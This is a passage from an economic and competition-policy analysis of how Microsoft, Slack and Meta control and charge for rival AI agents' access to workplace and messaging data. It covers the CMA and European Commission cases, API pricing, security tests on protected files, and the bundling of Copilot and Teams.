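An anonymous AI company complained to the CMA that outside agents needed a Copilot licence to use Work IQ. This conflicted with Microsoft's assurance that rivals use the same APIs as it does. The company also said that ordinary access through Graph was inferior to what Copilot gets.

The claim about the licence was correct at the time but is now out of date. In April, Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* still listed a Copilot licence as a requirement. On 2 June, the day before the company's submission, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would open the Work IQ API to all customers on 16 June and charge by use, with no per-user licence. Its current documentation confirms that access no longer requires a Copilot licence.

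In May, Microsoft let users without a Copilot licence search SharePoint, but not OneDrive, through the Retrieval API on a pay-as-you-go basis. According to a notice Microsoft sent to administrators, the users' employer also had to hold at least one Copilot licence, and an administrator had to turn on the pay-as-you-go option. One licence costs little for an employer with hundreds of staff. The exclusion of OneDrive matters more, because employees often keep drafts there before sharing them.

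| Route into Microsoft 365 | What the agent gets | Copilot licence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph | Messages, files and other records | Not required |
| Retrieval API | Extracts from SharePoint, OneDrive and connected systems | Required for OneDrive; otherwise one per company, plus charges for use |
| Work IQ API | Selected context, Copilot's answers, actions and working storage | Not required since 16 June 2026 |

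The claim that Graph is inferior is harder to check. The Anonymous Provider of AI Services listed several areas where Graph seemed to fall short, including Teams meetings, protected files, documents open in an Office program, and information about who works with whom. It acknowledged that outside agents could partly reach some of this. Microsoft's marketing supports the general point. In *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs*, Microsoft promises "intelligence you can't get from the data alone" and says Work IQ has an index that searches by meaning, a memory for each user, and up-to-date information about people's roles and how they work together. If that is accurate, an agent that gets only messages and files through Graph has less to work with than Copilot.

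The same announcement also weakens the complaint, because it offers outside developers "the same intelligence layer that powers Copilot". One part of the new API returns the material Copilot would use to answer a question, and the outside agent then writes its own answer. Microsoft's statement to the CMA about equal APIs was therefore much closer to the truth on 16 June than when Microsoft made it on 4 June. Copilot might still have features that outside agents lack, such as the ability to use an unsaved paragraph in an open Word document.

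Neither submission to the CMA includes a test of how much better an agent works with Copilot's level of access. A good test would have the same AI model handle a set of contract renewals, first through Graph and then through Work IQ, and compare the errors. Running Copilot on the same renewals would show whether it had any further advantage. Microsoft has offered outside agents more access since June, but without such a test we can't say how much of the gap with Copilot it has closed.

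### What Microsoft charges

Microsoft charges for the Work IQ API in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each without an annual commitment, according to Licensing School's *Work IQ FAQs* (2026). Reading a message or sending an email through the API's tools costs a tenth of a credit. If an employee's agents made 200 such requests a day for 220 working days, the employer would pay $44 a year, compared with $360 for a Copilot licence at $30 a month. The $44 excludes the separate, variable amount Microsoft charges when Work IQ searches for context or reasons about it.

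An employer's Copilot licence covers an employee's use of Work IQ within Copilot, but the employer pays again, with no free allowance, if an outside agent such as Claude uses Work IQ for the same employee. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, likewise reported that customers would pay when outside agents used their data this way. An employee's question may therefore cost the employer nothing extra in Copilot but something in Claude. The treatment is more equal for longer tasks like the renewal example, because Microsoft also bills by use for Copilot Cowork, its agent for such tasks, as its *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains. But Microsoft receives the money in both cases, so it could offset the charge for Cowork with a discount elsewhere, whereas Anthropic would have to fund any such discount for Claude itself.

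Administrators can set budgets and hard caps on this spending. These protect the employer from an agent that makes far more requests than expected, but they could also stop an outside agent halfway through a renewal. The employer must also turn on billing before anyone can use the Work IQ API, and that extra decision can delay a rival's agent. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* includes Graph and the admin center, where customers manage these charges, in the software under investigation.

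Customers who use Work IQ with a rival's agent now pay Microsoft, the surface owner, for access, which somewhat supports the surface thesis. But the basic charge for tools is low, and the agent can avoid it by using Graph, as long as Microsoft keeps Graph useful.

Work IQ also does some of the work that an outside model would otherwise do. Microsoft's own AI models select and organise the relevant context before the outside agent receives anything. Microsoft says this saves tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. The customer may therefore pay Anthropic less and Microsoft more for the same renewal. The outside agent also depends on Microsoft's selection. If Work IQ leaves out the finance director's message, even an excellent model may offer too large a discount.

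Microsoft has since extended this approach beyond the office suite. *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026) describes a platform that combines a company's knowledge and business data for AI agents to use. Under the single-monopoly-profit argument, we would expect Microsoft to sell this context to every agent.

### The security case for limiting connectors

Microsoft has a serious argument for restricting outside connectors. Once a connector sends a contract to another company's system, the employer has less control over who stores it and for how long. Even a live search can reveal a secret project's name through a file title.

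To support this argument, Microsoft published tests of Copilot and three outside products, with results as of 18 May 2026. It asked each product to summarise the same SharePoint file and changed the file's protection between tests. Some files had a sensitivity label, a tag such as "confidential" that can also encrypt the contents. In some tests there was also a policy that blocked Copilot from processing the file. The main results were as follows:

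| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User may not open it | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| User may open it, no special protection | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Labelled sensitive, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Does not read it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Encrypted, but user may open it | Reads it | Does not decrypt it | Does not decrypt it | Does not decrypt it |
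| Encrypted, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Does not read it | Does not decrypt it | Does not decrypt it | Shows a preview |
| Encrypted, with limits on extracting text, and open in Excel | Does not read it | Summarises it | Does not apply | Summarises it |
| On a site closed to the user's group | No access | No access | No access | Gives a brief summary from search data |

The basic permissions worked on ordinary sites, where no product read a file that the user could not open. A synced copy could still have let a product do so after permissions changed. The more specialised protections were less reliable. The outside products could read a sensitive file even if a company had configured Copilot not to access it.

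That result partly reflects how Microsoft designed the protection. The policy in the test applied to Copilot, so it would not be expected to stop Claude. Microsoft could enforce a similar policy in its API and refuse to send the file to any AI product. Claude's summary from the closed site may also reflect a weakness on Microsoft's side. The white paper's notes on outdated copies cover only ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that Claude searched live, so Microsoft's own search probably supplied the information.

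In the test of an encrypted file that the user was allowed to open, Copilot could read the file and none of the outside products could, which supports the anonymous company's complaint. If the signed contract in the renewal were encrypted this way, Copilot could find the notice period but Claude could not. The white paper does not establish whether Microsoft withholds the means to decrypt such files or the other firms have not built the feature.

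The tests have other limits. They cover SharePoint files but not email or Teams messages, and Microsoft does not report how often it repeated each request. Claude's results are also inconsistent, because it did not decrypt an encrypted file in one test but showed a preview in another after Microsoft had added a further restriction. The tests measured access to protected files, so they can't show which product gives better answers.

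Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings, and describes the movement of data to outside AI tools as "a business risk for Microsoft and its customers". But most of its recommendations do not require anyone to use Copilot. It wants outside products to search live where possible, respect encryption, recheck permissions and keep logs that customers can export. An employer could reasonably demand all of these from Anthropic or OpenAI. The security case is therefore a stronger argument for strict conditions on connectors than for reserving access for Copilot. Live search would still strengthen Microsoft's position, because every search would pass through an interface that Microsoft controls and can charge for.

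### Google Workspace

Google's office suite uses the same basic procedure. An outside agent requests OAuth scopes for Gmail, Calendar or Drive, and an administrator can allow, limit or block it. Google also reviews outside apps that ask to read users' Gmail messages and can require a security assessment, which is a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI. Like Microsoft, Google has its own agent, which it could favour. An employer choosing its first office suite can compare the two firms' terms for outside agents, but that choice is worth much less to an employer that already has years of email and contracts in Microsoft 365.

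## Restricting and charging for access: Slack and WhatsApp

In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, told outside developers that they could no longer keep lasting copies of its customers' messages. In January 2026 Meta removed rival AI assistants from its messaging service WhatsApp, and later readmitted them for a fee. Salesforce and Meta both have AI products of their own.

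### What Slack changed

If the employer in the renewal example used Slack instead of Teams, the finance director's limit on discounts would be in a Slack channel. Under the terms Slack (2022) introduced that September, a developer could build a product on such messages and charge for it. No clause specifically stopped the developer from exporting messages in bulk or storing them for years. But Slack could end a developer's access without giving a reason or notice, and it capped its liability to developers at $100. In December 2024 Slack (2024) added an explicit ban on using the data to train large language models.

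Slack announced the new terms on 29 May 2025. They applied at once to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones. Slack (2025) revised the wording in October but kept the main restrictions.

| Issue | Terms from September 2022 | Terms from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk export of messages and files by outside apps | No specific ban | Forbidden without a further agreement |
| Lasting copies or indexes | No specific ban | Forbidden for data from Slack's search interfaces; brief caching allowed |
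| Selling an app to other organisations | Allowed | Requires Slack's approval or a partnership agreement |
| Using the API to compete with Slack | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Slack's right to end access without notice | Yes | Yes |

Slack also slowed the two API methods that apps use to read channels and threads. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a newly installed commercial app can make one request a minute and get at most 15 messages per request, unless Slack has approved it for the Marketplace, its official app store. A customer's own app can make at least 50 requests a minute and get up to 1,000 messages per request. Reading a million channel messages would take the commercial app 46 days and the customer's app about 20 minutes.

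Marketplace apps keep the faster rate, but they aren't allowed to use it to export messages in bulk. The Marketplace is also hard for a new company to enter. Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) quotes the Marketplace guidelines, which list apps with fewer than ten active workspaces among those that may be unsuitable. A start-up may therefore have to find its first ten organisations with a slow test version that it isn't allowed to sell.

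### Why the customer's consent isn't enough

The change matters a great deal to companies like Glean, which sells a single search tool for all the software an employer uses. Like a synced connector to Microsoft 365, this kind of tool builds an index before anyone asks a question. To build the index and keep using it, the search company has to read messages in bulk and store the results, and Slack's terms prohibit both.

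An employer that wants Glean to index its messages can't waive these rules, because the terms are a contract between Slack and the developer. They require the developer to get the employer's explicit permission, but forbid bulk export even with that permission. Slack's supplemental terms confirm that the employer owns its messages, but ownership doesn't give it the right to choose how an outside product reads them.

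The employer could build an index itself, because Slack exempts software that an organisation makes for its own use. Slack's published limits do not block such internal tools, although Zulip, which sells a competing chat service, wrote that they effectively did. The exemption is of little use to Glean, because Slack counts it as commercial distribution if a search company gives customers a template for a "custom" app that connects to the search company's product. The exemption helps a bank with hundreds of programmers, which can build its own search tool, more than a company of a few hundred people, which will usually have to buy one.

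Other companies had to adapt too. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), many Slack customers had relied on outside apps to keep long-term, indexed copies of their messages. Dust, which sells AI agents to businesses, told its customers that Slack's Marketplace terms prohibited bulk indexing and enterprise search. It said it was working with Slack to get an app listed.

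### What Slack offers instead

Slack said it made the change to protect data. It argued that an app it had not checked could take large amounts of sensitive conversation, and that bulk copies could undermine controls such as private channel membership. This concern is serious because an outside copy may not reflect later changes in permissions.

In *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era*, Slack (2025) announced two alternatives: the Real-time Search API, which lets an app search messages and files without copying them, and an MCP server for AI agents, which Slack was developing with Anthropic. At first only selected partners could use the search API, and in October Slack (2025) still described its release as limited. So Slack restricted the old method several months before most developers could use the new one.

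Live search works well when the manager asks for a draft contract renewal and the agent searches Slack for recent messages about discounts. It works less well if the manager wants a list of every discount promised in the past two years, because the agent depends on Slack's search to find them all. Slack also restricts when an agent may search. According to Slack's *Real-time Search API* documentation, an app that searches as a bot, instead of on a particular user's credentials, needs a token that it gets when someone messages or mentions it. The terms forbid apps from gathering data in the background unless it relates to a user's question.

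Slack has since softened the change for existing customers. Its plan to slow down apps they had already installed was due to take effect in September 2025, but Slack postponed it to March 2026 and then dropped it. The October terms also clarified that an app may briefly store search results that it needs in order to work. Under these terms, Glean can still answer questions about Slack messages by searching them live. To keep a full index, it would need a separate agreement with Slack or Salesforce, which sells a competing agent called Agentforce.

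### Meta and WhatsApp

WhatsApp is mainly a consumer service, and AI companies wanted access to its users more than to the information stored in it. The case is still relevant to office software because WhatsApp's owner closed an interface it had previously opened.

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which a travel agency might use to answer customers. AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants that people could message like any other contact. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among these assistants. Teresa Ribera heads competition policy at the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

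Meta announced a ban on these assistants on 15 October 2025. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026, leaving only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta defended the exclusion partly by arguing that technical pressures justified it and that rivals did not need access to WhatsApp.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. On 4 March Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. In April the Commission reached the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, but this didn't satisfy the Commission. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before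 15 October 2025, including free access.

The order is an interim measure, so it applies while the European Commission is still investigating. To impose one, the Commission must find that the company has "at first sight" broken competition law and that there is an urgent need to act because competition is at risk of serious and irreparable harm, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

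On the first part, the Commission found that WhatsApp had probably been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It considered the ban an apparent abuse of that position, because Meta had refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". On the second, it reasoned that newcomers could still challenge large companies in the market for AI assistants, but might no longer be able to by the time it reached a final decision. It did not have to prove that rivals had already lost users. The Commission rarely uses this power, and Ribera said it had last used it in 2019.

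Slack's API and Microsoft Graph are also infrastructure that their owners built for outside developers and opened to them. If Microsoft suddenly closed Graph to rival agents, a regulator could make much the same argument. A case against Slack would be harder, because the regulator would first have to show that Slack was dominant even though many companies use Teams.

The order will last until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 if that comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. It has yet to rule on whether Meta broke the law.

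### When a fee amounts to a refusal

Meta complained in a statement that the order lets "some of the largest companies in the world" use for free a product that other businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point about OpenAI, which could afford a moderate fee. But Ribera said Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain, and the order also protects much smaller companies.

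Even a small fee per reply can use up the income of an assistant that most people use for free. OpenAI has about one subscriber for every 18 weekly users, and at that ratio a $20 monthly subscription brings in $1.11 per user. If another assistant earned the same amount and sent each user ten replies a day, a fee of 0.37 cents per reply would take all of its income, leaving nothing to pay for computing.

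An agent that does office work can usually bear a higher fee, because employers pay for it and its work is worth more. At Microsoft's basic rate for Work IQ, a renewal that took 50 requests would cost five cents, excluding any charges for searching or reasoning. That fee alone wouldn't keep out an agent that saves the sales manager ten minutes.

A large fixed fee is a bigger obstacle. The software vendor that Andrew Ng described wanted over $20,000 for an API key. That would be more than $50 a person for an employer with 400 staff, and more than $1,000 a person for one with 20. The fee would also deter a start-up that only wanted to test whether its agent worked with the vendor's data. Slack charges nothing for a Marketplace listing and instead controls access through its conditions.

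Whether a fee excludes a rival also depends on what the owner charges for its own agent. In the earlier bargaining example, the outside agent was worth 100 a year to the employer after computing costs, and the owner's agent was worth 80. If the owner sells its agent for 50 above cost, the employer gains 30 from using it. The outside company can match that offer while charging up to 70 above its costs, so it could pay an access fee of up to 70.

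Now suppose the owner sells its agent at cost, perhaps because it expects to earn the money back on the office suite. The employer then gains the full 80 from the owner's agent, so the outside company can charge at most 20 above its costs. Any access fee above 20 shuts out the better agent, although the same fee would not have done so in the first case.

A regulator therefore needs to look at both prices together. It could ask whether the owner would still break even on its own agent if it had to pay the access fee itself. The owner could pay a fee of up to 50 if it sold the agent for 50 above cost, but no fee if it sold the agent at cost. The test is strict because it protects rivals that are only as good as the owner's agent, as well as better ones. It also requires the regulator to work out what the owner's agent costs to run, which is difficult when the owner sells it as part of a larger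 package.

### Telling protection from exclusion

An owner may want both to protect its customers and to hold back its rivals, so its stated reasons are a poor basis for judging an access rule. More useful tests are whether the owner follows the rule itself, whether a milder rule would have worked, and whether rivals lost customers.

Meta's ban is hard to explain as a way to protect its systems. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp while every rival assistant had to leave. Meta could have reduced technical strain by limiting how many messages each business sent, but it banned one type of product regardless of how much traffic each company caused. It also readmitted the same assistants in March once they were willing to pay, which suggests that its systems could handle them. The Commission rejected the technical argument in its decision.

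The evidence that the ban harmed competition is less complete, because the Commission only had to show a risk. OpenAI can reach people through its own app, so losing WhatsApp was unlikely to threaten its survival. A start-up whose users mostly found it through WhatsApp would have been in much greater danger. The number of users that Luzia and Poke lost between January and June would measure the harm better than anything that happened to ChatGPT.

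Slack's case is harder to judge. Slack has to index messages for its own search to work, and there is an innocent explanation for why it forbids outside companies to do the same. Slack already stores the messages, so its own index doesn't give them to another company that might lose them. A comparison with Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent, would be more revealing. If Salesforce copies Slack messages into a separate index for Agentforce, it is taking some of the risks that it forbids Glean to take.

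Slack has other rules that are harder to justify on security grounds. Outside developers may not train language models on customers' messages, even if a customer agrees. Yet Slack's supplemental terms give Salesforce ownership of "aggregated machine learning results" and direct customers to instructions for opting out. Slack's *Developer policy* also forbids apps that "replicate or compete with" its core products. That rule protects Slack's business, whether or not it also benefits customers. It predates the current AI products, so it is poor evidence of what Slack intended in May 2025.

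Slack could probably have set a milder rule. It has a separate interface, the Discovery API, that lets companies it approves export messages in bulk to archive them, search them for evidence in legal cases or check for leaks. Slack could have offered search companies a similar arrangement if they agreed to recheck permissions, as Microsoft advises for outside connectors, and to delete data when a customer asks.

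Slack could reply that an archive is safer than a search tool. A few lawyers use the archive, whereas every employee uses the search tool, so a permissions mistake could expose a private channel to the whole company. That would justify stricter conditions for Glean than for an archiving company, but it doesn't explain why Slack refuses bulk indexing even to search companies that have passed its security review. Zulip's suggestion that Slack could simply warn users is less convincing, because the person who dismisses a warning may not be the one whose messages leak.

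Slack's decision to exempt existing installations is also hard to reconcile with its security argument. An unchecked app that a customer installed in April 2025 keeps the old, faster rate, while the same app installed in June can get only 15 messages a minute. Slack may have wanted to avoid breaking tools its customers relied on, which would be a sensible compromise. But established products keep an advantage over new ones for reasons unrelated to safety.

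Little public evidence exists on whether Glean or Dust lost customers because of the change. One could compare Glean's renewal rates at companies that use Slack with those at companies that use Teams, before and after May 2025. If renewals fell only at the companies using Slack, and those companies switched to Salesforce's own search or agent, the case for foreclosure would be strong. If renewals stayed steady because live search worked nearly as well, the harm would be small, even though the rule was broader than necessary.

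## Selling the assistant together with the office software

A surface owner can win customers for its own agent, without refusing access to anyone else's, by including it with software employers already pay for. A rival then has to persuade those employers to make a separate purchase. Microsoft sold its chat and meetings product Teams this way for years, until the European Commission objected. It now sells some versions of Copilot in a similar way.

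### How a bundle works on a buyer

Suppose the sales manager's employer has 300 staff and a Microsoft 365 subscription, and Microsoft adds a basic assistant to the suite at no extra charge. The employer doesn't need a new budget or contract, and its security staff have already approved Microsoft as a supplier. Nobody has to install anything, because an update adds the assistant to Outlook as a button beside the email thread about the renewal.

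To use a rival's assistant, the employer has to compare products, agree a contract, check how the rival stores data, connect it to the mailbox and train the staff. Say this work costs $18,000. Spread over a year, that is $5 a month for each of the 300 employees. Suppose also that the rival charges $20 a month and that its assistant is clearly better:

| Per employee per month | Included assistant | Rival's assistant |
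|---|---|---|
| Value of the work it does | $30 | $50 |
| Extra price | $0 | $20 |
| Cost of adopting it | $0 | $5 |
| Gain to the employer | $30 | $25 |

The employer keeps the worse assistant because the rival's is worth only $20 more to it, which is less than the $25 it would cost to buy and adopt. If Microsoft charged $20 separately for its assistant, the employer would gain only $10 from it and would choose the rival. A rival can displace an included assistant only if its extra value to the employer exceeds its full price plus the cost of adopting it.

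The adoption cost per person is highest for small employers. If the total were $18,000 regardless of company size, then spread over a year it would come to $50 a month per person in a company of 30 and 50 cents in a company of 3,000. Training costs rise with the number of staff, but a security review takes about as long for a small company as for a large one.

Microsoft may raise the price of the suite to cover the cost of the included assistant. Suppose it adds $8 a month. The employer pays the $8 whichever assistant its staff use, so the increase doesn't help the rival. The rival would win if the employer could save the $8 by buying the suite without the assistant, because choosing the rival would then be worth $33 a month instead of $25. In this example any discount above $5 would be enough.

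The employer can also buy the rival's product for only some of its staff. If the 40 people who handle contracts each got $100 of value a month from it, buying it for them would be worth the money, even though the $18,000 would then come to $37.50 a month per person. So a bundle is a strong defence against a rival that is somewhat better at everyday tasks, but a weak defence against a rival that is far better at a few valuable tasks.

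### The Teams decision

Microsoft included Teams in its Office 365 and Microsoft 365 suites for businesses, so customers who wanted Word and Outlook got Teams as well. Slack complained to the European Commission, and alfaview, a German video-conferencing company, later did too. On 25 June 2024 the Commission told Microsoft its preliminary view that Microsoft had, since at least April 2019, abused a dominant position in online office applications by tying Teams to them (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*).

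Bundling is especially effective for a chat product, as in the messaging example from Choi and colleagues, because coworkers need to be on the same one. Most companies will settle on one product, probably the one they already have.

When the Commission opened the case in July 2023, it said Microsoft might be defending its position in office software as well as restricting competition in communication tools. A chat product could threaten an office suite much as the browser once threatened Windows.

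In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft tried to settle the matter by changing how it sold Teams. The Commission called those changes "insufficient", according to National Technology News' *EU accepts Microsoft commitments to resolve Teams competition case*. Microsoft improved its offer in May 2025, when it faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes. The Commission invited comments on the offer until 16 June, and both complainants then withdrew their complaints.

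On 12 September 2025 the Commission made Microsoft's commitments legally binding. Microsoft agreed to:

- sell versions of its suites without Teams at a reduced price
- give customers with long-term licences repeated chances to switch to those versions
- make rival communication tools work better with its own products
- let customers move their data out of Teams to competing services

The lower price works like the discount in the example above. Better interoperability and data export make it easier to adopt a rival, and the chances to switch let a customer leave before its agreement expires.

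Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025) reported that Microsoft paid no fine and that rivals and customers raised no serious objections to the final offer. Because the case ended in a settlement, the Commission never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the law, and it would have to argue that point from the start in a case about Copilot.

Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide from 1 November 2025, according to its *Evolving our productivity offerings*. It also cut the price of one suite for frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, by €1 per user per month when bought without Teams. The commitments did not require this discount. An employer with 300 such workers would save €3,600 a year, which would not pay for much of a replacement for Teams.

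There is little public evidence yet on whether the commitments have helped Slack, alfaview or other rivals. A low number of switches would be hard to interpret, because customers had more than six years between April 2019 and the decision to fill Teams with messages and train their staff to use it. Those who stay may prefer Teams, or may only want to avoid the trouble of moving. New companies would be a better test, because they have no old messages to move. If many of them bought the suite without Teams and chose a rival, that would suggest the bundle had been holding rivals back.

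An assistant depends less than Teams did on colleagues using the same product. The sales manager can draft a contract with Claude while the finance director uses Copilot, and each can read what the other sends. Colleagues' adoption therefore doesn't help a bundled assistant spread as it helped Teams, unless staff begin to share agents or build joint procedures around one product.

### Copilot Chat, paid Copilot and the E7 suite

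Microsoft offers two workplace assistants with similar names. Copilot Chat comes at no extra cost with most business licences. The sales manager can paste the customer's email into it and ask for a reply. Microsoft 365 Copilot is paid and can also search the manager's mail, files, chats and meetings to find the thread, the signed contract and the limit on discounts.

| Product | How Microsoft sells it | Extra price per user per month |
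|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | With most business licences | None |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | As a separate licence | $30 list price, often discounted |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot within E7 | In a package with office, security and agent-management software | Part of the package price |

Copilot Chat is the closest parallel to Teams. The anonymous provider of AI services also pointed out its "free bundled access" to the CMA. An employer gets no money back for leaving Chat unused, so a rival's basic assistant faces the full hurdle in the example.

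But Chat also competes with Microsoft's own paid product. An employer whose staff mostly want help with wording may see no reason to pay $30 a month for the paid version. Microsoft therefore has to make Chat good enough to keep people from trying ChatGPT, but not so good that they never need to upgrade. A rival without a free workplace product doesn't face this trade-off.

The paid version lacks the advantage of being free, but Microsoft still has the existing contract, the security approval and the place in Outlook. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in July that many customers were also getting discounts of 20 to 40%, which lower the monthly price to between $18 and $24.

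E7 brings paid Copilot closer to being bundled with Microsoft's office software. The package combines Copilot with E5, a premium version of Microsoft 365, and with Entra, which handles sign-in, and Agent 365, which is used to supervise agents. Suppose an employer would have paid $75 a month for the other parts, and the package costs $90. Adding Copilot then costs the employer $15 instead of the $30 list price, so a rival assistant priced at $20 is $5 more expensive than Copilot rather than $10 cheaper. To judge whether such a package excludes rivals, a regulator would need to compare its price with the price of the same package without Copilot.

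Another company that wrote to the CMA, an anonymous provider of enterprise software, said Microsoft had used its power in office software to "capture various adjacent products and services". E7 fits that description in one respect, because it gives a customer that mainly wants better security a reason to take Copilot too. But Microsoft still sells the parts separately, and an employer can refuse the package without losing Word or Outlook, a choice customers did not originally have with Teams.

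Microsoft also uses default settings for billing. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that from 1 December 2026, Microsoft automatically turns on usage-based charges for eligible services under Copilot Business, its licence for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 Copilot Credits per user per month, or $40 at one cent each, which is more than the list price of a full Copilot licence. A company with 300 licences could spend $12,000 a month before reaching the limit, although the reseller that manages its account can set the limit to zero. Under the default limit, staff can give Copilot larger jobs without anyone at the company making a new purchase, whereas a rival must first get the company to approve one.

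### When customers don't know about the cheaper version

A discount for leaving out the assistant works only if buyers know about it. In July 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft had misled Microsoft 365 customers when it added Copilot to their subscriptions and raised the price. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA is examining whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan. Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over similar conduct.

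Both cases concern what Microsoft told its customers, not whether selling Copilot with Office harmed rival assistants, so they are of little use in judging tying under competition law. They are still relevant to remedies, because a suite without Copilot would not help rivals if Microsoft mentioned it only to customers who were about to cancel.

The consumer plans also show how an owner can earn money from an assistant that some customers never open. Microsoft (2026) told investors that revenue from consumer subscriptions had grown 24% in the year to the June quarter, and attributed this to higher revenue per user. Growth slowed to 17% in the next quarter, partly because the year-earlier revenue had begun to reflect a price increase. These figures don't distinguish customers who wanted Copilot from those who let their subscription renew at a higher price. Employers with purchasing departments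 are less likely than consumers to overlook a cheaper plan.

### The case for bundling

Microsoft told the CMA that it faces vigorous competition and that its products bring customers substantial benefits. Many of a bundle's advantages do save the buyer money. For example, an employer that already trusts Microsoft might avoid an $18,000 review. A single supplier is also easier to hold responsible when an agent sends the wrong contract, since there is no second company to blame.

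Paid Copilot is also optional, and customers can combine it with rival assistants. The sales manager's employer could keep Microsoft 365, decline Copilot and connect Claude to the mailbox through Microsoft Graph. It could also buy Copilot for most of its staff and Claude for the contracts team.

Some employers may buy an assistant for the time they expect it to save, regardless of bundling. Microsoft says that a trial at NHS England, which runs the health service in England, found that Copilot saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. Over 220 working days a year, that is about 13 hours a month, for a licence that costs at most $30 a month. An employer that believed the figure would hardly need a package discount to buy one. But the result is a reason to buy an assistant in general, not necessarily Copilot, since a rival's product might have saved as much time or more.

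These arguments are convincing for paid Copilot when Microsoft sells it separately. They are weaker for E7 if the discount brings the price of Copilot below what it costs to run. Customers like packages because of the savings from a single contract, but those savings don't justify charging nearly the full price to a customer that wants only part of a package. For Copilot Chat, much depends on what it costs Microsoft to provide. If a basic assistant costs only a few cents a month per user, a fair discount for leaving it out would also be a few cents, and rivals would have to compete with a very cheap product. If heavy use costs Microsoft several dollars, charging nothing for it is harder to justify. The CMA asked businesses about both bundling and default settings when it opened its investigation.

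### How many customers have bought Copilot?

Most Microsoft 365 customers have not bought the paid assistant, but the share that has bought it roughly doubled in the first half of 2026.

| When Microsoft reported | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | Over 450 million | About 4.4% |
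| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 464 million | About 6.5% |
| October 2026 | No new figure | 470 million | Unknown |

The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), whose count excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use only Copilot Chat. Microsoft gave no total for July, so the table uses an estimate from *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). The October total comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). If Microsoft added another 10 million Copilot seats between July and October, as it did in the quarter before, the share would now be about 8.5%.

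The total includes many frontline workers, who account for much of the recent growth in seats and would get little from an office assistant. If 100 million of the 464 million seats in July belonged to frontline workers and none of them had Copilot, the share with Copilot among the remaining seats would still have been only 8.2%.

At full list price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3% of Microsoft's revenue. A 40% discount on every seat would reduce that to $6.5 billion. Both sums are large for a new product, but Microsoft's hold on office suites has not given it a similar hold on paid assistants. OpenAI has no office suite, yet it had more paying subscribers in March than Copilot had in July, although many of OpenAI's subscribers pay for private use.

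The number of Copilot seats sold is a weak measure of demand for Copilot. By July, two months after E7 went on sale, customers had bought millions of E7 seats, which include Copilot. The accounting firm EY alone accounted for 400,000. Microsoft added about 10 million Copilot seats in the same quarter, so if it counts E7 buyers among them, a sizeable part of the increase may have come from the package. Some of those employers would have bought Copilot anyway, but others may have wanted the security software and accepted Copilot because it added little to the bill.

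Large employers' purchases are better evidence that Copilot can compete on its merits. Reviewing a rival costs a company with 50,000 staff very little per employee, and such a company can afford to test several assistants. Yet the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose more than eightfold in a year, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and Volkswagen plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. These buyers also get the largest discounts and are the most likely to buy E7, so bundling may still have influenced their choices.

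### How much do people use it?

In July, Microsoft reported that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. In October, it reported that daily users had grown by almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Employers are therefore unlikely to be paying for licences that nobody uses.

But Microsoft did not say how many daily users there were, and rapid growth can start from a low base. It had also just merged its consumer and business versions into one product, so the October figure may include people without a paid business licence. Another of its measures, "high usage", means more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a given month, even if some use Copilot only once.

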